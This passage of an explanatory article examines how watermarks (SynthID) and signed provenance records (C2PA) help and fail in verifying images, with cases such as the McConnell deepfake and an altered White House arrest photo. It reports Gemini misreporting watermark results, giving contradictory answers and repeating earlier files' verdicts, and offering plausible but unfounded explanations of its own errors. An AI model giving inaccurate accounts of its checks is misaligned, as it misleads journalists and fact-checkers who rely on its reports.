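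Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, compared with 18 for the hypothetical detector used earlier. If 1% of the files being checked are marked, a file that tests positive has about a 91% chance of having the mark, while a file flagged by the hypothetical detector had only a 15% chance of being fake. But those rates come from Google's own test and may not apply to its public checking tools.

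The 99.72% also covers only marked images, so it doesn't measure the share of all AI-made images that SynthID can find. Many generators don't use SynthID. According to the portal's FAQ, which Rijo quotes, a file without a detected watermark may have come from one of those generators or been edited so heavily that the signal was lost.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-made. How weak depends on the share of AI-made pictures in such disputes that have a readable mark, which nobody knows. Suppose a reporter starts at even odds that a picture is AI-made. A negative result lowers the chance to about 29% if 60% of AI-made pictures have a readable mark, but only to about 44% if 20% do.

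### How Content Credentials bind a history to a file

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The process works like this:

1. A camera or program writes a record of what it did, such as when it took the picture or which editing tools someone used.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a long number that changes if anyone alters the contents, and adds the hash to the record.
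3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the company or person the key belongs to.
4. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
5. Anyone checking the picture recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to test the signature. The check fails if the file or the record has changed since the last signature.

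A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true or complete. Someone could get a valid signature for an AI-generated picture by photographing it on a screen, which can also defeat Lars Daniel's phone inspections.

An unedited photograph can also appear in a misleading context, such as with a false caption. Adobe Research notes this problem, and aims to tell viewers about a picture's history instead of labelling it "real".

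A missing provenance record is even weaker evidence than a missing watermark. Taking a screenshot removes the record, many platforms discard it on upload, and most cameras never create one.

### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky entered the hospital on June 14, 2026, and made few public appearances afterward. In early July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, connected to tubes, spread on X and Reddit. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it on July 8, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the watermark had survived repeated screenshots.

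Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's checking page, which found a watermark from OpenAI's tools. The watermark used Google's SynthID technology, but the picture wasn't made with Google's AI. OpenAI had started using SynthID only that May, so a picture made with its tools in April would have had no such watermark.

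A SynthID mark alone wouldn't have proved the scene false, since OpenAI's tools can also edit real photographs. Payne also pointed out that the tubes and wires merged without connecting to anything, the machines in the background were distorted, and no credible news organisation had reported that McConnell was on life support. Together with the watermark, this evidence made a strong case, which took about a day to put together.

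On July 12, McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre with his wife, Elaine Chao. The conservative activist Laura Loomer and others suggested that AI had made it, and some people claimed it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) checked the photograph for PolitiFact with Google's and OpenAI's tools, and neither tool found a mark.

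That couldn't rule out AI, because somebody could have made the photograph with another generator. McCullough therefore asked two forensic specialists, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University and Hany Farid, and neither found evidence of AI. The newspaper in McConnell's hand matched that day's Washington Post sports page, and PolitiFact found no earlier copy of the picture online.

Stamm said there is no ironclad way to tell when someone took a photograph once it has passed through the internet. Content Credentials from a signing camera could have helped here if the office had published the signed file. They would have shown the camera model and the date on its clock, though the clock could have been wrong.

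The watermark was much more useful for exposing the fake than for authenticating the real photograph. The same is true of everyday fact-checks. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used SynthID to show that a picture of Britain's home secretary came from OpenAI's tools. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles about fake images but doesn't recommend relying on it alone.

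Older methods, such as checking when a picture first appeared online, can be enough to disprove a claim. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* reports that a picture presented as a march on May 16, 2026 contained a Google mark and had been online since at least February. The date alone disproved the claim. The mark was less direct evidence, because it would also appear if someone had used AI to retouch a photograph of the real march.

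### When the watermark check fails

In several small tests, checking tools missed marks in AI-generated images. EBU Spotlight (2026), run by European public broadcasters, photographed a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI, and SynthID didn't detect the mark. eWeek found that OpenAI's tool recognised a ChatGPT picture but not a screenshot of it, although the mark in the McConnell fake had survived screenshots. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the checker was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

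None of these tests was large enough to give an error rate. They do show that a forger might escape detection by accident, by cropping a picture or photographing a screen. Some people also share tools that they claim can remove SynthID. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) is more positive about SynthID but says it doesn't solve AI misinformation.

False positives are possible too. According to the portal's FAQ, the system can in very rare cases react to a file that never had a watermark. Even very rare errors can add up, because Google now handles more than a million checks a day in Search, Chrome and its Gemini chatbot. If half of the files had no mark and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the tools would wrongly flag about 500 files a day.

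### When the chatbot gets the result wrong

Until October 2026, most people who wanted to check for a SynthID watermark had to ask Gemini. This added a possible source of error, because Gemini could misreport a correct result from the decoder.

On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. For *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), journalists at The Intercept asked Gemini to check the White House picture for SynthID.

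| Test | Gemini's answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|
| First | Google's AI had probably made or altered it |
| Second, after publication | "An authentic photograph", with no mention of SynthID |
| Third, less than an hour later | Not made with Google's AI |

The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. Google said that it couldn't reproduce that answer, and never explained it.

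Someone certainly altered the picture. Noem's version showed a different expression, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she hadn't cried, and the White House responded to questions by saying that "the memes will continue". But we don't know whether anyone used Google's AI, so we can't tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third was a false negative.

The second answer looks like a reporting error, because Gemini described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's picture from the first test rather than the one the journalists were asking about.

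Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a more consistent fault. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes how Schenk made a picture and a video with Gemini, then took a real photograph and video on a phone. He opened four chats and uploaded one real and one AI-made file to each, in different orders. In all four, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second, so it called real files AI-made and missed watermarks that were certainly there.

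This was a good experiment because Schenk knew where every file came from, and colleagues got the same result with other files. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests supported this. Schenk doesn't say how long the fault had existed, so journalists who checked several files in one chat before the fix should check them again.

The fault probably doesn't explain all of The Intercept's results, because Gemini's first answer distinguished between the White House picture and Noem's even though both were in the same chat. In both cases, the person who reports a watermark result needs to see the decoder's own output. OpenAI's page already showed that output, and Google's public portal now does too.

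### When the photograph is real but the mark may be too

A SynthID mark doesn't show whether AI invented a picture or someone used AI to edit a real one. Google's sample result states only that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) goes too far in saying that a mark "almost guarantees" AI generated the file. Removing a passer-by from a holiday photograph with Google's AI should also leave a mark.

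This ambiguity makes the five pictures that Full Fact investigated in October 2026 hard to classify. Google's tool flagged them as made or edited with AI, but the politicians or others who had posted them denied it. The tool may have been wrong. But a politician may not know that an assistant brightened a picture with an AI tool, or that a phone app used AI automatically. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that it accepted there was a problem. The best way to tell which explanation is right would be to run the original camera files through the same tool, then check them again after each edit.

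The German photographer Georg Berg had a similar problem in February 2026. He had photographed four elderly men in traditional Swiss clothes and edited the picture in Adobe Lightroom, adjusting the men separately from the background. When he uploaded it to Gemini, the chatbot responded that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of it. Berg says he used no generative AI.

In *Systemic False Positive in SynthID Attribution for Professional Photography Workflows* (2026), a report to Google's programme for security flaws, Berg argues that his careful editing created patterns that the decoder mistook for a watermark. heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) repeats this explanation as fact, but it hasn't been established. SynthID's decoder looks for a particular pattern, and ordinary edits would rarely produce it by chance. Berg relies partly on Gemini's own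 account of what went wrong, but chatbots often give plausible explanations without having access to the cause. Gemini could instead have misreported a negative result, as it may have done with the White House picture.

Berg's picture also had valid Content Credentials listing his edits. They are good evidence for his account, though they can cover only the programs that wrote to the record. The original camera file, which he offered to Google, would be better evidence. Google's programme rejected his suggestion that Gemini compare a watermark result with any signed history before answering. The suggestion was sensible, because a journalist would want to know if the two conflicted.

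Someone could exploit the ambiguity. If a genuine photograph showed a candidate taking an envelope of cash, an ally could ask Google's AI to brighten it slightly, post the new copy and invite people to check it. The portal would correctly find a mark, and many people would conclude that the photograph was fake. The best defence would be to find an earlier copy without the mark. Nobody seems to have documented this trick, but during the Makerfield by-election someone created a false "original" to discredit another picture.

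### Which generators do the public tools cover?

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Until then, only selected journalists, researchers and media professionals could use it. The site checks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Google says it has marked more than 180 billion pictures and videos since 2023, and 240,000 years of audio.

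Other companies have their own checkers, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may need to try several.

| Tool | Whose output it can recognise | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini | Google | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI | Images, audio |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Images, video, audio |
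| TikTok's checker | ByteDance's tools, including TikTok and CapCut | Images, video |

eWeek's small test shows why the choice of tool matters. Gemini didn't recognise a ChatGPT picture, and OpenAI's page didn't recognise pictures from Gemini, even though both companies use SynthID. The new portal solves that problem for its four companies, but not for Meta or ByteDance.

Free models that people run on their own computers are a bigger gap. Their makers may add a watermark, but a user who controls the software can often turn it off. ElevenLabs, whose technology made the fake Biden robocall, isn't among the four companies on the portal's front page. Files made before a company adopted SynthID, including most of the fakes from the 2024 elections, also lack its watermark.

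Users must sign in to the portal with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and Google sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. An election authority therefore couldn't use it to scan 3 million posts, as Britain's pilot did with other software. According to Rijo, Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. That may worry a journalist with a confidential recording.

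For video and audio, the portal shows which segments contain a mark. This could help in a case like the one in Ghana, where a campaign claimed that someone had added one passage to a genuine speech. A mark in only that passage would strongly support the claim, but finding no mark would not help settle the dispute.

Nvidia also sells a detector that looks for general signs of AI in video instead of relying on watermarks. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with a demonstration version. Readers need to know which tool produced a result, because "Nvidia's detector found nothing" could refer to this detector or the one that checks for watermarks.

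### What happens to signed records online

Content Credentials work best when everyone who handles a file keeps them, but social media platforms often don't. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms with its Content Credentials intact. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

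Platforms can also misinterpret metadata they do read. In May 2024, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose metadata indicated AI use. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs they had edited, including one by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. That July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

The metadata may have been accurate in those cases, since editing programs can record small uses of AI. Meta's mistake was to label content "made with AI" when the metadata showed only that someone had used an AI tool. The label "AI info" is less misleading, but it tells the viewer very little.

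A signature can also be wrong. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in 2025. That September, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots, to put a valid Nikon signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken, including an AI-generated one.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation works only if people's software checks for it. It also penalises honest photographers, because a checker can't easily tell their pictures from forged ones signed with the same certificates. Nikon was still right to do this, since a signature proves nothing if anyone can obtain one for any picture.

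There seems to be no published case in which a signed provenance record settled an election, fraud or court dispute. This doesn't mean the method fails, because few people owned a camera or phone that could sign its files during the disputes described here, and a valid record may stop an argument before it becomes news.

A signed recording would have been more useful in the Thiagarajan case, where there were no independent witnesses, than a signed photograph would have been in the dispute over Harris's crowd. But the signed record of the device, time and place could have exposed whoever made the recording.

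Fraud victims have even less to gain for now. Ordinary phone calls carry no signed record, whether the voice is real or cloned. Arup's employee could have treated a missing signature as a warning only if genuine meetings with the chief financial officer were always signed.

### Do the new laws close the gap?

Marking would be much more useful if every AI generator did it. This is unlikely as long as marking is voluntary, according to an analysis cited in Fstoppers' *Google Adds Watermarks to AI Photos*. The European Union and California now require marking in some cases.

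Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. They don't have to do so when the AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's material. An organisation or professional that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did, but this duty doesn't cover purely personal use. These requirements are narrower than EBU Spotlight's summary of the Act, which says that all AI-generated or modified content has had to be labelled since August 2, 2026.

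The editing exception should reduce the number of real photographs with AI marks. It also leaves companies to decide when an edit becomes substantial, and they may set different thresholds.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026, it has required their providers to put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and audio these systems generate. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, where technically feasible. Providers must also let users add a visible label and offer a free tool that checks for the provider's own marks. They can be fined $5,000 a day for a violation.

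From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users whether a file has provenance data that meets an accepted standard, and they may not knowingly remove it. These rules address the failure that The Washington Post found. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state will have to let users add a hidden disclosure of where a file came from.

These laws should make marks more common and the absence of a mark somewhat more informative. If a file has a 50% chance of being an AI fake and 20% of AI fakes have a readable mark, finding no mark lowers that chance to about 44%. If 80% of AI fakes have one, the chance falls to about 17%. But the laws apply to companies rather than forgers, and someone who plans to disrupt an election can choose a small generator or a free model. The fakes that matter most may therefore be the least likely to have a mark. As marking spreads, people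 may also trust unmarked files more than they should, as the Oversight Board warned about Meta's labels.

The table compares watermarks and signed records with detectors, whose error rates in independent tests varied widely by tool and type of file.

| | Detectors | Invisible watermarks | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Any file of a type the tool accepts | Files from generators that add a mark the tool can read | Files from cameras and programs that create a record, if nobody has removed it |
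| What a positive result means | The file resembles known fakes | A participating AI tool probably made or edited the file | The key holder signed this history, and the file hasn't changed since |
| How they fail | Unfamiliar generators, noise, compression, ordinary editing | Cropping, heavy editing, deliberate removal, misreported results | Screenshots, platforms that discard metadata, faulty cameras, incomplete histories |
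| What a negative result means | The tool found too little sign of AI; a weak tool would often miss a fake | The tool found no mark it can read; another generator may have made the file | Nobody signed the file, or someone removed the record; real and fake files both often lack one |
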